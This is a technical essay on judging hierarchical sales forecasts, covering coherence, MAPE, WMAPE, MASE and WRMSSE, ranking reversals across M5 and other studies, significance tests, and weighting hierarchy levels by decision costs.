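Kolassa sees no more reason to expect medians to add up than other quantiles, since a median is the 50% quantile. A shop might decide how much stock to hold using the 95% quantile of demand, the level that demand has a 95% chance of staying below. Few statisticians would expect the 95% quantiles of several shops to add up to the 95% quantile for the whole chain, because the shops seldom all have exceptional demand on the same day.

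Hu and Kang (2026), in *Coherence is not enough*, compared the sum of the regional 95% quantiles with the 95% quantile of the national total, using Australian tourism data for 76 regions in eight states. Over 28 successive forecasts, each one quarter ahead, the median gap was 160% of the width of the 90% prediction interval for the national total. Since they used normal distributions, this implies that the regional standard deviations typically added up to about 4.2 times the national one.

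Hu and Kang also prove that linear reconciliation cannot solve the problem. For any linear reconciliation method and any quantile except the median, there are normal distributions for which reconciling the quantiles gives a different result from reconciling the distributions and then calculating their quantiles. The median is an exception here only because normal distributions are symmetric, so their medians equal their means.

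Kolassa recommends judging coherent forecasts by squared error, possibly with weights for the different series, and calls it the only measure whose best forecasts are coherent. That is also too strong. Gneiting describes a whole family of measures, the Bregman functions, that all reward the mean. One of them, for a forecast $x$ and an actual value $y$, is

$$\frac{y}{x} - \log\frac{y}{x} - 1$$

This measure does not depend on the unit, since doubling both $x$ and $y$ leaves it unchanged. So an error measure can be unit-free, like MAPE, and still reward forecasts that add up. But this measure is undefined when either value is zero, so it would not work for slow-selling products.

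If each series has a fixed weight in a sum of squared errors, the mean is still the best forecast. Weighting each squared error by the same day's actual value instead rewards forecasts above the mean because, by Gneiting's result, it multiplies the density by $y$.

### How serious the conflict is

If a series has a symmetric distribution, its median equals its mean. Kolassa accepts MAE and MASE for coherent forecasts in that case, but notes that the daily sales of a slow-selling product are not symmetric. The total must also be symmetric, which is not guaranteed if the series depend on each other. Suppose two products each sell 1, 2 or 3 units with equal probability, but only in the combinations 1 and 2, 2 and 1, or 3 and 3. Each product has a median of 2, so the medians add up to 4. The total is 3, 3 or 6, so its median is 3. MAPE conflicts with coherence even when the distributions are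 symmetric, because the (−1)-median of each of these products is 1, although its mean and median are both 2.

Forecasters can also require coherence from the start and choose the coherent forecasts with the lowest expected error. Kolassa mentions this option for MAPE but considers it a sign of confusion about what the forecaster wants. In the example with two uncorrelated series, the best coherent forecasts by MAPE are about 0.87 for each series and 1.74 for the total. Their expected MAPE over the three series is 64.4%, compared with 60.9% for the best incoherent forecasts (0.693 for each series and 2.674 for the total). Requiring coherence raises the expected MAPE by 3.5 percentage points, and the coherent forecast of the total is less than half the total's mean.

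With 100 independent series, the best coherent forecast depends heavily on the measure. By MAPE, it is 0.698 for each series, hardly different from 0.693, and the total is still 65% too low. By pooled WMAPE, it is about 1.97, almost equal to the mean. The pooled WMAPE is 29.8% at that value and 29.9% at the mean. So although WMAPE rewards the median for each separate series, pooled WMAPE rewards coherent forecasts close to the mean in a large hierarchy of independent series.

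This weakens Kolassa's case against WMAPE, which the commentary treats as a rescaled MAE. If every unit of error costs the same on every level, the pooled WMAPE ranks coherent forecasts by their total cost, even if a better incoherent set exists. The objection to MAPE remains. So does the objection to a WMAPE calculated for the bottom level alone, because it rewards forecasting the median, which makes the total too low when demand is skewed.

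Coherence does not make forecasts useful for a particular decision either. In an example from Hu and Kang, a manager wants to divide 85 units between two shops with average demand of 40 and 60 units. Running short by one unit costs nine times as much as having one left over in the first shop, and 1.5 times as much in the second. A standard least-squares adjustment that makes the two means add up to 85 gives 32.5 and 52.5 units. The division with the lowest expected cost is 51.1 and 33.9, and the least-squares division has an expected cost 35% higher. In their tourism data, the ranking of mean-based forecasts and forecasts based on 80% quantiles also reverses when they replace squared error with a cost that differs between shortages and surpluses.

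Kolassa's commentary responds to *On the evaluation of hierarchical forecasts* (Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes, 2023) and contradicts one of their recommendations, although they do not recommend MAPE. They do not seem to have published a direct reply. According to Hu and Kang, however, a later review by Athanasopoulos and colleagues, including Kourentzes, also discusses the fact that quantiles do not add up. The disagreement appears to be about how much this should matter when choosing an error measure, not about the mathematics.

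Kolassa would prefer forecasters to predict a joint distribution for the whole hierarchy, which describes how the series vary together. Such a distribution can be coherent, meaning that the lower-level values sum to the totals in every possible outcome, and each user can take whichever summary of it suits the decision. Kolassa acknowledges that measures for judging these distributions are still at an early stage.

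In practice, the differences can be much smaller than in the gamma example. *Reconciliation of probabilistic forecasts with an application to wind power* (2018) found that using the median instead of the mean made forecasts only slightly more accurate by MAE. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large empirical study in which the choice of error measure had little effect on the average ranking of methods. These results are plausible for series with fairly symmetric errors, but they are weak evidence about slow-selling products, for which the median can be zero.

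### Whether reconciliation helped at Cdiscount

The choice of measure can also determine whether making forecasts coherent seems worthwhile. Huard and colleagues tested two ways of making their separate forecasts for the 3,628 series coherent. Least-squares projection minimises the sum of squared changes to the forecasts, and the other method minimises the sum of absolute changes. The table shows the results, in thousands of euros, for one of their algorithms forecasting six weeks ahead.

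| Forecasts | MAE | RMSE |
|---|---|---|
| Separate, not coherent | **7.97** | 120.39 |
| Least-squares projection | 8.80 | 120.31 |
| Smallest absolute changes | 8.07 | **120.03** |

Reconciling the forecasts by least-squares projection reduced RMSE by less than 0.1% but raised MAE by 10%. The pooled WMAPE over the whole year would also rise by 10%. Huard and colleagues tested three algorithms with four settings each, and least-squares projection lowered RMSE and raised MAE in all 12 cases.

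Least-squares projection could not have raised RMSE. If we treat all the forecasts for one week as a single point in a space with 3,628 dimensions, the coherent forecasts form a flat subspace that always contains the actual sales. Projection moves the forecasts to the nearest point of that subspace. The original forecasts, the projected forecasts and the actual sales then form a right-angled triangle whose longest side runs from the original forecasts to the actual sales, so the projected forecasts are at least as close to the actual sales as the original ones were. Distance in this space is the square root of the sum of squared errors, so the guarantee applies to RMSE but not to MAE.

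Least-squares projection can reduce squared error while increasing absolute error. For example, four products sell 10 units each, and all four forecasts are exactly right, but the separate forecast of the total is 50 instead of 40. The projection shares the discrepancy of 10 units equally among the five series, lowering the forecast of the total to 48 and raising each product's forecast to 12. The sum of squared errors falls from 100 to 80. The sum of absolute errors rises from 10 to 16, because the error in the total shrinks by only 2 units while each of the four product forecasts is now wrong by 2.

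Something similar probably happened at Cdiscount, where projection can spread an error on a large series over thousands of small ones, many with no sales in a given week. The algorithm in the table combined its predictors according to their absolute errors, so medians that do not add up may also have contributed. They cannot be the whole explanation, because MAE also rose, from 8.04 to 8.85, when the same algorithm used squared errors.

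Huard and colleagues care more about MAE because they think typical weeks matter more to decision-makers than extreme ones, so they used the separate forecasts for the rest of their study. But reconciliation does not always make MAE worse. In the wind power study, most of the reconciliation methods lowered the average MAE, and the best one reduced it by 35% for 24-hour output at one site and by 27% at another.

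## How often rankings change in larger comparisons

The share of method pairs that change order between two error measures varies widely across large studies. In one simulation, MAPE and MASE rank about 3% of pairs differently, while among the leading entries in the M5 competition the share is closer to a quarter. Moving from one level of a hierarchy to another can change a ranking even more. Some of these changes would disappear if the same methods were tested on other products or months.

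One of the main conclusions of the first M-competition in 1982 was that the ranking of forecasting methods depends on the error measure. Makridakis and Hibon repeated it in *The M3-competition* (2000), which used 3,003 series. The University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page describes the M3 conclusions as similar to those of the first two competitions. The main M3 conclusions were published without formal significance tests. Koning and colleagues added such tests in *The M3 Competition* (2005), comparing each method with the best one and with the average, and found that accuracy differed significantly between methods.

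### A marketplace with 1,887 customers

In *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, Islam and Mohammed (2026) measured how much a ranking changes between two levels of one hierarchy. They work for Field Nation, an American marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site jobs. Their series cover the value of each customer's completed work over the 67 months up to July 2026. Of the 5,779 customers in that period, 1,887 had enough history to be included.

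The study covers 24 methods and one reference, the seasonal naive forecast, which repeats the value from the same month a year earlier. One of the 24 methods is the company's production baseline, which adjusts last year's value for recent growth. Each forecast covers the next six months.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
|---|---|---|
| Series | 1 | 1,887 |
| Starting dates for forecasts | 22 | 8 |
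| Methods compared | 19 | 25 |
| Measure used for ranking | WMAPE | Mean RMSSE |
| Rank of the production baseline | 2 | 23 |
| Methods significantly better than it | 0 | 19 |
| Methods significantly worse than it | 10 | 4 |
| Errors pooled in each test | 126 | 66,068 |

RMSSE, the root mean squared scaled error, is the squared-error counterpart of MASE. Here it divides each method's error for a customer by the seasonal naive forecast's error for the same customer, and the mean weights all customers equally.

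The two columns differ in more than the hierarchy level, so Islam and Mohammed checked the other differences one at a time. With the same 19 methods and the same eight starting dates, the baseline ranks second on the total and seventeenth for customers. Ranking the total by RMSSE instead of WMAPE moves the baseline up to first. Weighting customers by volume moves it only from twenty-third to twentieth. So neither the error measure nor the size of the customers explains why the baseline ranks lower for customers than on the total.

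The result still matters for the choice between MAPE and WMAPE because the two weight the levels so differently. In a hierarchy of 1,887 customers and their total, the total has 0.05% of the weight in MAPE and half in the pooled WMAPE. In the study, ten of the 18 methods compared with the baseline are significantly worse than it on the total, and at most four of the 18 fail to beat it significantly for customers. At least six methods are therefore significantly worse than the baseline on the total but significantly better for customers. For these methods, the level weights could decide whether they rank ahead of the baseline, depending on the size of the differences in error.

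In a typical month the market total moves by 7% of its average level, while the median customer's spending moves by 32%. Repeating last year's pattern works well for a smooth seasonal total, but for a single customer it also repeats last year's one-off projects.

Islam and Mohammed then divided all 5,779 customers into groups and forecast each group's total with the 19 shared methods. The table shows the baseline's rank by median WMAPE.

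| Groups | Customers per group | Rank, grouped by size | Rank, grouped at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14 | 6 |
| 25 | 231 | 14 | 10 |
| 125 | 46 | 16 | 15 |
| 625 | 9 | 16 | 16 |

When customers are grouped by size, most of the fall happens in the first step down from the total, even though each group still contains more than a thousand customers. The middle levels of a hierarchy can therefore rank methods more like the bottom level than like the total.

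The baseline's rank on the total is less certain than its rank among customers. By RMSSE, it ranks first on the total in the check described above but fifth in the group analysis, which has 23 forecasts of the total. A ranking based on about twenty overlapping forecasts of one series changes easily.

The same procedure gives a similar result on the M5 data, summed by month and forecast with seven simple methods. A baseline of the same kind ranks first on the total, the three states and the ten stores, fourth on the categories and departments within stores, and last on the 30,490 series for single products in single stores. The effect is weaker on Australian tourism data, whose bottom-level series are smoother. The baseline again falls from first to last, but only one of its six rivals is significantly better at the bottom level, compared with all six on M5.

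### Paired tests and average ranks

A rank does not show whether the difference in error between two methods could be due to chance. Since all methods forecast the same values, analysts can test this with a paired test, which compares two methods case by case. A month that is hard to forecast raises both methods' errors, and subtracting one error from the other removes much of that shared increase.

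Islam and Mohammed used the Diebold–Mariano test. It takes the difference between the two methods' errors at each step, averages these differences, and divides the average by its standard error:

$$\text{DM} = \frac{\bar{d}}{\text{SE}(\bar{d})}$$

The standard error accounts for the correlation between errors in neighbouring months. A result above about 2 or below about -2 is conventionally significant. If the differences were independent and equally variable, increasing their number from 126 to 66,068 would make the standard error about 23 times smaller, so a difference about one twenty-third as large would be significant.

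Islam and Mohammed conclude that the test result depends on the amount of pooled error, but their own check supports a narrower conclusion. Because one economic shock can affect thousands of customers in the same month, they averaged the differences across customers within each month and repeated the test on the 25 monthly averages. All 19 methods were still significantly better than the baseline, although 25 is far fewer than the 126 errors available for the total. The number of values was not decisive, because averaging over many customers had made each value much less noisy.

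With enough data, even tiny differences become statistically significant. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares ten forecasting models on computer traffic at the payment company Alipay. The best model, CrossFormer, differs significantly from all nine others. Its average advantage over PatchTST, another neural network, is only 0.03 standard deviations, but the p-value is below $10^{-196}$.

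Average ranks are another way to compare many methods. The analyst ranks the methods on each series and averages each method's ranks, so that a huge error on one series costs no more than one last place. The Nemenyi test then gives the smallest gap between two average ranks that counts as significant. For $k$ methods and $N$ cases it is

$$\text{CD} = q\sqrt{\frac{k(k+1)}{6N}}$$

where $q$ depends on $k$ and is about 3.6 for 25 methods at the usual 5% level.

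In the marketplace study, $N$ is 10,341 and the critical difference is 0.37. IMAPA, a simple method for intermittent series, has the best average rank, 10.33, although it is only fifth by mean RMSSE. Four other methods are within 0.37 of it, so the first five are not significantly different. But each customer contributes up to eight cases, which are not independent. With one case per customer, the critical difference rises to 0.92, and about seven methods are statistically tied for first. The baseline, with an average rank of 16.84, is far behind either way.

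With enough series, this test also separates methods that are practically equal, because its critical difference shrinks with the square root of the number of series, $N$, as a standard error does. Islam and Mohammed recommend it for large data sets on the mistaken grounds that, unlike p-values, it does not inflate with the number of series.

### A reversal that disappears on a closer look

*Foundation or Formula?* appears to contain a ranking reversal between MAPE and MASE. The study compares TimesFM-3, a pretrained neural network that Google released in August 2026, with five classical methods on 7,200 artificial series. The series were generated by simulating nine known processes 200 times at each of four lengths: 24, 48, 96 and 200 observations. Each method forecasts the next 12 values.

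The apparent reversal is on a seasonal process with a 12-month cycle. If $z_t$ is the change from the same month a year earlier, then

$$z_t = 0.6\,z_{t-1} + 0.5\,z_{t-12} - 0.3\,z_{t-13} + \varepsilon_t$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise. The seasonal pattern therefore drifts over the years. AutoARIMA, which chooses an ARIMA model automatically, can in principle find the exact form of this process.

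| Method | MAPE | MASE, 24 values | MASE, 48 | MASE, 96 | MASE, 200 | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal naive | **2.36%** | **1.029** | 1.021 | 1.005 | 1.053 | **1.03** |
| TimesFM-3 | 2.80% | 1.321 | 1.295 | 1.124 | 1.161 | 1.23 |
| AutoARIMA | 2.86% | 2.284 | **1.014** | **0.886** | **0.886** | 1.27 |

The seasonal naive forecast ranks first by MAPE, while AutoARIMA ranks first by MASE at every length of 48 or more. The paper attributes this to MAPE's unequal treatment of forecasts that are too high and too low.

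However, the paper gives only one MAPE for each process, which appears to be an average over all four lengths. The average MASE, calculated here from the separate results, ranks all six methods in the same order. MAPE is between 2.25 and 2.30 times the average MASE for every method, so the two measures are almost proportional. AutoARIMA loses its lead in both averages because, with only two years of data, it did not fit a seasonal model to any of the shortest series.

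The paper's explanation is also unlikely because MAPE's reward for low forecasts is negligible when errors are only 2% or 3%.

The same comparison is possible for the eight processes other than the intermittent one, where MAPE is undefined. Six methods on each process give 120 pairs of methods in total, and MAPE and the average MASE rank 116 of them in the same order. The two measures choose a different best method on only one process, where the top three methods are within 2% of each other on both measures. Agreement is more likely with these data because almost all the series have values of about 100 or otherwise well above zero.

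On the intermittent process, where about 70% of the values are zero, the choice of measure matters much more. TimesFM-3 ranks first of the six methods by MASE at every length but fifth by RMSSE. Its forecast is a median, which is close to zero for such series, and a constant forecast of zero has an even lower MASE. Replacing the median with the average of the model's nine forecast quantiles brought its RMSSE level with that of the best methods for intermittent demand.

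Significance tests can also disagree on such data. The study used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which numbers the paired differences from smallest to largest in size and adds up the numbers for each method's wins. Suppose method A beats method B by 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 units on five series and loses by 20 on a sixth. B is better by 0.83 units on average, but A's wins add up to 15 and B's only to 6. In a paired t-test, which uses the average difference, the result would be in B's favour.

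Similarly, on the intermittent process, the seasonal naive forecast was slightly more accurate than TimesFM-3 on about two thirds of the series and much less accurate on the rest. TimesFM-3 was significantly better at every length under the t-test, but the difference was not significant under the Wilcoxon test.

### Evidence that rankings are stable

Xue and colleagues report that rankings by MAE and by mean squared error agree well. They measure agreement by rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The overall correlation for the ten models is 0.733. The same model is best on both measures in 54.4% of tasks. The study reports 232,200 cases because it counts each of the ten models separately in each of 23,220 tasks.

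The overall correlation hides a clear pattern. CrossFormer ranks first on both measures, and the three weakest models rank last in the same order. The changes are all among the six models in between:

| Model | Type | Rank by MAE | Rank by mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | Pretrained | 2 | 5 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Pretrained | 3 | 6 |
| PatchTST | Trained on these data | 4 | 2 |
| TiRex | Pretrained | 5 | 7 |
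| iTransformer | Trained on these data | 6 | 3 |
| TSMixer | Trained on these data | 7 | 4 |

Among these six, the rank correlation is −0.26. Every pretrained model falls and every model trained on the Alipay data rises, so someone choosing between the two types would reach opposite conclusions depending on the error measure, even though the overall rankings look similar. Xue and colleagues explain the changes by the greater sensitivity of squared error to large misses. The study does not include MAPE, WMAPE or levels of a hierarchy, so it provides no direct evidence of how often rankings differ between those measures or levels.

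*On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures* reports a large study that compared several kinds of measure and found that the choice had little effect. Discrepancies were especially small within a category, such as percentage measures or scaled measures. But the study used average ranks, which remove much of the difference between MAPE and WMAPE. On a single series, MAE, MASE and WMAPE must rank methods identically, because each divides the same total error by a number that is the same for every method. Averaging the ranks then gives every series equal weight, whichever measure produced them, so the study's result cannot show what happens when large series count more than small ones.

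*A Look at the Evaluation Setup of the M5 Forecasting Competition* (Hewamalage, Montero-Manso and colleagues, 2021) offers a closer comparison, ranking leading M5 entries by several measures on the full hierarchy. One measure is MAE over all series at all levels, which ranks methods in the same order as the pooled WMAPE. Another is sMAPE, averaged within each level and then across levels. The rank correlation between the two is 0.62, which corresponds to roughly a quarter of the pairs of methods changing order. Since sMAPE is not MAPE and the levels had equal weights, the disagreement mainly reflects the weights within levels. MAPE's own level weights could have moved the rankings further apart.

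### Separating reversals from noise

To find out how much of a ranking is due to chance, Hewamalage and colleagues randomly divided the M5 bottom series into two halves of 15,245, built a hierarchy from each half, and compared how the same methods ranked in each. They repeated this 76 times and called the average rank correlation between the halves "rank stability". The table gives rank stability for the 50 best entries.

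| Measure | Levels count equally | Series count equally |
|---|---|---|
| MASE | 0.70 | 0.99 |
| sMAPE | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| WMAPE for each series, then averaged | 0.88 | 0.98 |

The ranking hardly depends on which half of the products is used when every series counts equally, as in MAPE. It is less reliable when every level counts equally, because a few series at the top then have a large influence. MAE over all series, which stands in for the pooled WMAPE, has a stability of 0.64 between different sets of products, which is about the same as its agreement with sMAPE on the same data. Changing the measure therefore affects the ranking about as much as changing the products, even though rankings from the full data set would be somewhat more stable than those from its halves.

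A stable ranking may not be useful. At the bottom level, sMAPE has a stability of 1.00, but every method would have got its best score by multiplying all its forecasts by zero.

Rankings are even less stable over time. Hewamalage and colleagues compared how methods ranked in the first 14 days of the M5 test period and in the last 14. On the competition's official measure, a weighted RMSSE that gives each of the 12 levels equal weight, the rank correlation is −0.14. With 50 methods, that is only about one standard error from zero, so it is safer to treat the two rankings as unrelated than to infer, as they do, that methods that did better in the first half did worse in the second. At the bottom level alone, the correlation on this measure is 0.74. The second half is also further from the last known sales, so part of the change may reflect how well methods forecast at different horizons.

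Ma and Fildes (2021), in *The performance of the global bottom-up approach in the M5 accuracy competition*, tested five methods over five 28-day periods. Two of the methods resemble the winning entries and train one model on all products, then add up its forecasts. The recursive version uses its forecasts for earlier days to predict later ones, while the direct version does not. The table shows the weighted RMSSE of both versions in each period. Period 5 is the official test.

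| Period | Bottom: recursive | Bottom: direct | Total: recursive | Total: direct | All levels: recursive | All levels: direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.817** | 0.827 | **0.400** | 0.561 | **0.597** | 0.680 |
| 2 | **0.824** | 0.852 | 0.558 | **0.550** | **0.669** | 0.683 |
| 3 | **0.845** | 0.867 | 0.589 | **0.238** | 0.658 | **0.515** |
| 4 | **0.814** | 0.835 | **0.213** | 0.565 | **0.477** | 0.652 |
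| 5 | **0.867** | 0.872 | 0.537 | **0.188** | 0.660 | **0.510** |

The recursive version wins at the bottom level in all five periods, by small margins. On the total, the margins are large but the winner varies between periods. In the official test, the recursive version loses over all levels, which looks like a reversal caused by the level weights. In three of the other four periods, it also wins over all levels.

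Ma and Fildes trace the instability to errors that are correlated across products. If $e_i$ is the error on product $i$, the variance of the error on the total is

$$\text{Var}\left(\sum_i e_i\right) = \sum_i \text{Var}(e_i) + 2\sum_{i<j}\text{Cov}(e_i, e_j)$$

Training on single products reduces the first part and ignores the second, which has hundreds of millions of terms in the M5 data. Unusual weather, for example, can push many errors in the same direction for one month. Ma and Fildes call the final M5 rankings "somewhat of a lottery" and recommend testing methods over several successive periods. Such testing also helps check whether a reversal between MAPE and WMAPE is real. If it is, the same method should win on one measure and lose on the other in most periods.

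### When reversals are likely

A small change in the weights can reverse the ranking of two methods with similar errors. The M5 comparison covers 50 leading entries out of hundreds, and most of them use similar techniques, which helps to explain why so many pairs change order. In the marketplace study, by contrast, the baseline is so far behind for individual customers that weighting customers by volume hardly improves its standing.

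**Series of very unequal size.** In the marketplace study, LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, has a lower mean MASE than the baseline (1.002 compared with 1.216) and a lower RMSSE for 65% of the forecasts. Yet its pooled absolute error is significantly higher according to the Diebold–Mariano test. This is probably because MASE counts all customers equally, while pooled errors in dollars come mostly from large customers. MAPE and WMAPE differ in the same way.

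Having many bottom series matters when one method is better at the bottom level and the other is better above it, as with SLOTH and ARIMA on M5. Such pairs are not unusual. In *Hierarchical Bayes meets hierarchical forecasting* (2026), models that encourage forecasts to add up are more accurate than standard alternatives at the lower levels of a tourism hierarchy and slightly less accurate at the upper ones.

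**Biased forecasts.** MAPE favours low forecasts, as Tofallis also warns, and MASE does too when many values are zero. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026) compared 38 methods for intermittent demand by their MASE and by the share of orders a company could fill completely if it stocked according to their forecasts. The rank correlation was −0.555, so methods that ranked better on accuracy tended to lead to fewer completely filled orders. The correlation was negative for every service target from 70% to 95%. The methods with the lowest MASE had little bias or forecast too low, while specialised methods for intermittent demand forecast too high during periods without sales.

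## Choosing the weights on purpose

Any single score for a whole hierarchy gives each level a weight, even if nobody chose the weights. In MAPE, a level's weight depends on its number of series, and in pooled WMAPE it depends on its sales volume. An analyst can instead estimate what an error on each level costs, based on the decisions that depend on the forecasts, and set the weights to match.

### What to settle before choosing a measure

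Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes wrote their 2023 paper as a practical guide to judging hierarchical forecasts. They discuss the scale and units of the series, intermittent series, the forecast horizon, the need for several test windows, and the different objectives that one set of forecasts may have to serve.

Hewamalage and colleagues describe a dilemma over scale. When a company forecasts sales for a budget, errors should count in proportion to their value in money. Dividing each series' errors by its own size makes large and small series comparable, but leaves the aggregated series with almost no influence because there are so few of them.

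The horizon usually depends on the decision, as the level does. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* gives examples from retail: a shop replenishes its shelves using daily forecasts, while a regional distribution centre and promotion planners use weekly ones. Good accuracy on one of these forecasts is weak evidence of good accuracy on the others.

Testing on several windows matters most at the top of a hierarchy, where Ma and Fildes found on the M5 data that the better method can change from one month to the next.

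The recommendation by Athanasopoulos and Kourentzes that Kolassa disputes is their support for measures based on absolute errors, such as MAE, WMAPE and MASE.

### The M5 competition's score

The organisers of the M5 competition chose their weights deliberately. Their measure is the weighted root mean squared scaled error, or WRMSSE. Salatiello, Birr and Kunz (2025), in *Hierarchical Time Series Forecasting Via Latent Mean Encoding*, give the formula for one series with $n$ past days and $h$ days to forecast:

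$$\text{RMSSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\frac{1}{h}\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(A_t - F_t)^2}{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(A_t - A_{t-1})^2}}$$

The numerator is the mean squared error of the forecasts. The denominator is the mean squared change from one past day to the next. As with MASE, days without sales in the test period therefore can't make the denominator zero.

The score for the hierarchy is a weighted sum over all 42,840 series:

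$$\text{WRMSSE} = \sum_{i} w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i$$

Each weight is proportional to the series' sales in the 28 days before the test. The organisers measured these sales in dollars, although the forecasts are in units. The series form twelve levels:

| Level | Series | Level weight if every series counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1 | 0.002% |
| State | 3 | 0.007% |
| Store | 10 | 0.02% |
| Category | 3 | 0.007% |
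| Department | 7 | 0.02% |
| Category in state | 9 | 0.02% |
| Department in state | 21 | 0.05% |
| Category in store | 30 | 0.07% |
| Department in store | 70 | 0.16% |
| Product | 3,049 | 7.1% |
| Product in state | 9,147 | 21.4% |
| Product in store | 30,490 | 71.2% |

All twelve levels are complete, so the sales weights again give each level 1/12 of the total weight, or 8.3%. The nine levels above the individual products contain only 154 series but have 75% of the weight. They would have 0.4% if every series counted equally.

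The pooled WMAPE would give the levels the same weights, but it divides the errors by something else. Let $V_i$ be the sales of series $i$, $V$ the grand total, $\bar{A}_i$ the series' average daily sales and $s_i$ the square root of the denominator above. Apart from small differences in how the two measures define sales,

$$\text{WRMSSE} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_i \frac{V_i}{V}\cdot\frac{\text{RMSE}_i}{s_i} \qquad\qquad \text{pooled WMAPE} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_i \frac{V_i}{V}\cdot\frac{\text{MAE}_i}{\bar{A}_i}$$

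WMAPE weights a unit of error equally in every series, while WRMSSE weights it in proportion to $V_i/s_i$, which is highest for series with large and steady sales.

Suppose a shop has 1,000 products that each sell one unit a day on average and typically change by 1.4 units from day to day. The shop's total typically changes by 100. In the weighted RMSSE, a unit of error on the total therefore counts about 14 times as much as a unit of error on a product. Now suppose every product forecast is off by 1 unit and the forecast of the total is off by 80. The products have an error of 100% and the total has an error of 8%, so the products account for 93% of the pooled WMAPE. Their RMSSE is 0.71 and the total's is 0.80, so they account for only 47% of the weighted RMSSE. Two measures with identical level weights can therefore differ in how much each level affects the result.

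Salatiello and colleagues report a small reversal that fits this pattern. They trained the same neural network once with squared error and once with a loss designed for sales counts. The squared-error version has the better WRMSSE (0.620 against 0.634), but the other version has the lower MAE on individual products (1.035 against 1.051) and the lower daily RMSE. A second network design shows the same reversal. They suggest that training with squared error suits the larger series. This is only weak evidence, because the differences are all below 3% and they don't report the spread between training runs.

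### What equal level weights assume

Equal weights imply something about costs. Suppose a unit of error on level $l$ costs $c_l$, and $E_l$ is the total absolute error on that level. If all levels are complete, the total cost is

$$\sum_l c_l E_l = V\sum_l c_l\,\text{WMAPE}_l$$

Dividing by $V$ and by the sum of the costs does not change the ranking of the methods. It gives the weight that each level should have in a score based on level WMAPEs:

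$$w_l = \frac{c_l}{\sum_k c_k}$$

Equal weights are right if a unit of error does the same harm at every level. If nobody uses the forecasts at some level, errors there do no harm, so that level's weight should be zero.

In a hierarchy with many levels, equal weights strongly favour errors that cancel. Suppose the M5 forecasts are coherent and all correct, except that the forecast for one product in one store is one unit too high. This adds one unit of error at each of the twelve levels, or twelve in total. If the forecast for another product in the same department and store is one unit too low, the two errors cancel at nine levels but leave two units at each of the three product levels, or six in total. The pooled WMAPE is then half as large, although twice as many products have the wrong stock.

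Choosing which levels to include is therefore a way of choosing weights. Abolghasemi, a forecasting researcher, compares two hierarchies of time periods on decision costs as well as accuracy. One follows statistical practice and goes up to eight-hour totals, while the other is based on the decision and stops at one hour.

### Stock in the stores and a budget for the chain

A chain has four stores, and each will sell 100 units next week. Method J forecasts slightly too little for every store. Method K makes larger errors for individual stores, but they cancel in the total. Each store orders the amount in its forecast, and each unit of error in that forecast costs €4 in either direction. The finance department budgets for the total, and each unit of error in the total forecast costs €1.

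| | J | K |
|---|---|---|
| Store forecasts | 94, 94, 94, 94 | 110, 90, 110, 90 |
| Forecast of the total | 376 | 400 |
| WMAPE, stores | **6%** | 10% |
| WMAPE, total | 6% | **0%** |
| Cost of stock errors | **€96** | €160 |
| Cost of budget errors | €24 | **€0** |
| Both costs | **€120** | €160 |

J is better for ordering stock and K is better for the budget. If the chain must use one method for both, the costs imply weights of 80% for the stores and 20% for the total. J then has a weighted error of 6% and K has 8%, the same ratio as their costs. With equal level weights, J would have 6% and K 5%, so the chain would choose K and lose €40 a week. The two methods tie when the total has 40% of the weight, and that weight would be right if a unit of budget error cost about €2.67.

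The chain could also use J for the stores and K for the budget, at a cost of €96. The forecasts would then be incoherent, with store orders for 376 units and a budget for 400. Sorting out that discrepancy every week might well cost more than the €24 saved.

Level weights cannot account for missing units costing more than surplus ones, because WMAPE treats the two alike. Suppose each missing unit in a store costs €8 in lost sales and each surplus unit costs €1. J's stores are 24 units short, which costs €192. K's stores are 20 units short and have 20 units too many, which costs €180. At these costs, K is better for ordering stock too, although its WMAPE for the stores is higher.

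### Four ways to report a comparison

| What the analyst reports | Advantage | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Errors by level | Readers can apply their own weights | No overall winner if different methods lead on different levels |
| One score with stated level weights | A single ranking that others can recompute | Someone has to justify the weights |
| Errors relative to a benchmark method | Comparable across levels and units | The result depends on the benchmark, and the size of the errors is hidden |
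| The cost of a decision | A ranking in money | It needs realistic costs and applies to that decision only |

A table of errors by level is the safest starting point, because readers can calculate the weighted score from it but cannot recover the level errors from a single score. The table may not be enough, since each level's error also depends on how the analyst weights the series within that level.

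Dividing by a benchmark removes the units but leaves the problem of weights. In *Hierarchical Forecasting at Scale*, Sprangers, Wadman and colleagues (2023) trained the tree-based method LightGBM on the M5 data, first with ordinary squared error at the bottom level and then with a loss covering all twelve levels. Training with the second loss reduced MAE by only 1% or 2% on the three product levels, but by 6% to 22% on the other nine.

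The overall improvement for the same forecasts depends on the weighting. It is less than 2% when the twelve ratios are weighted by the number of series, and 11% when the levels are weighted equally. Sprangers and colleagues report 5%, based on the MAE over all the series together.

### A cost taken from the decision

Zhou and colleagues included a scheduling experiment in the SLOTH paper. A retailer plans deliveries a week at a time, using forecasts for the same M5 hierarchy of departments and stores. A forecast that is too low leads to extra deliveries, and one that is too high leaves surplus stock. For each series the cost is

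$$c_u \times \text{shortfall} + c_o \times \text{excess} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,q \times \text{error}^2$$

where the shortfall is the amount by which the forecast is too low and the excess the amount by which it is too high. The penalties vary by level. On the total, $c_u$ is 2, $c_o$ is 50 and $q$ is 0.5, while for a department in a store they are 0.5, 30 and 2.

Zhou and colleagues compared three networks over five runs. They trained the first to minimise MAE, the second to minimise the task cost, and the third, SLOTH, to minimise the task cost while satisfying the constraints. The network trained on MAE had the lowest MAPE but a higher task cost than SLOTH.

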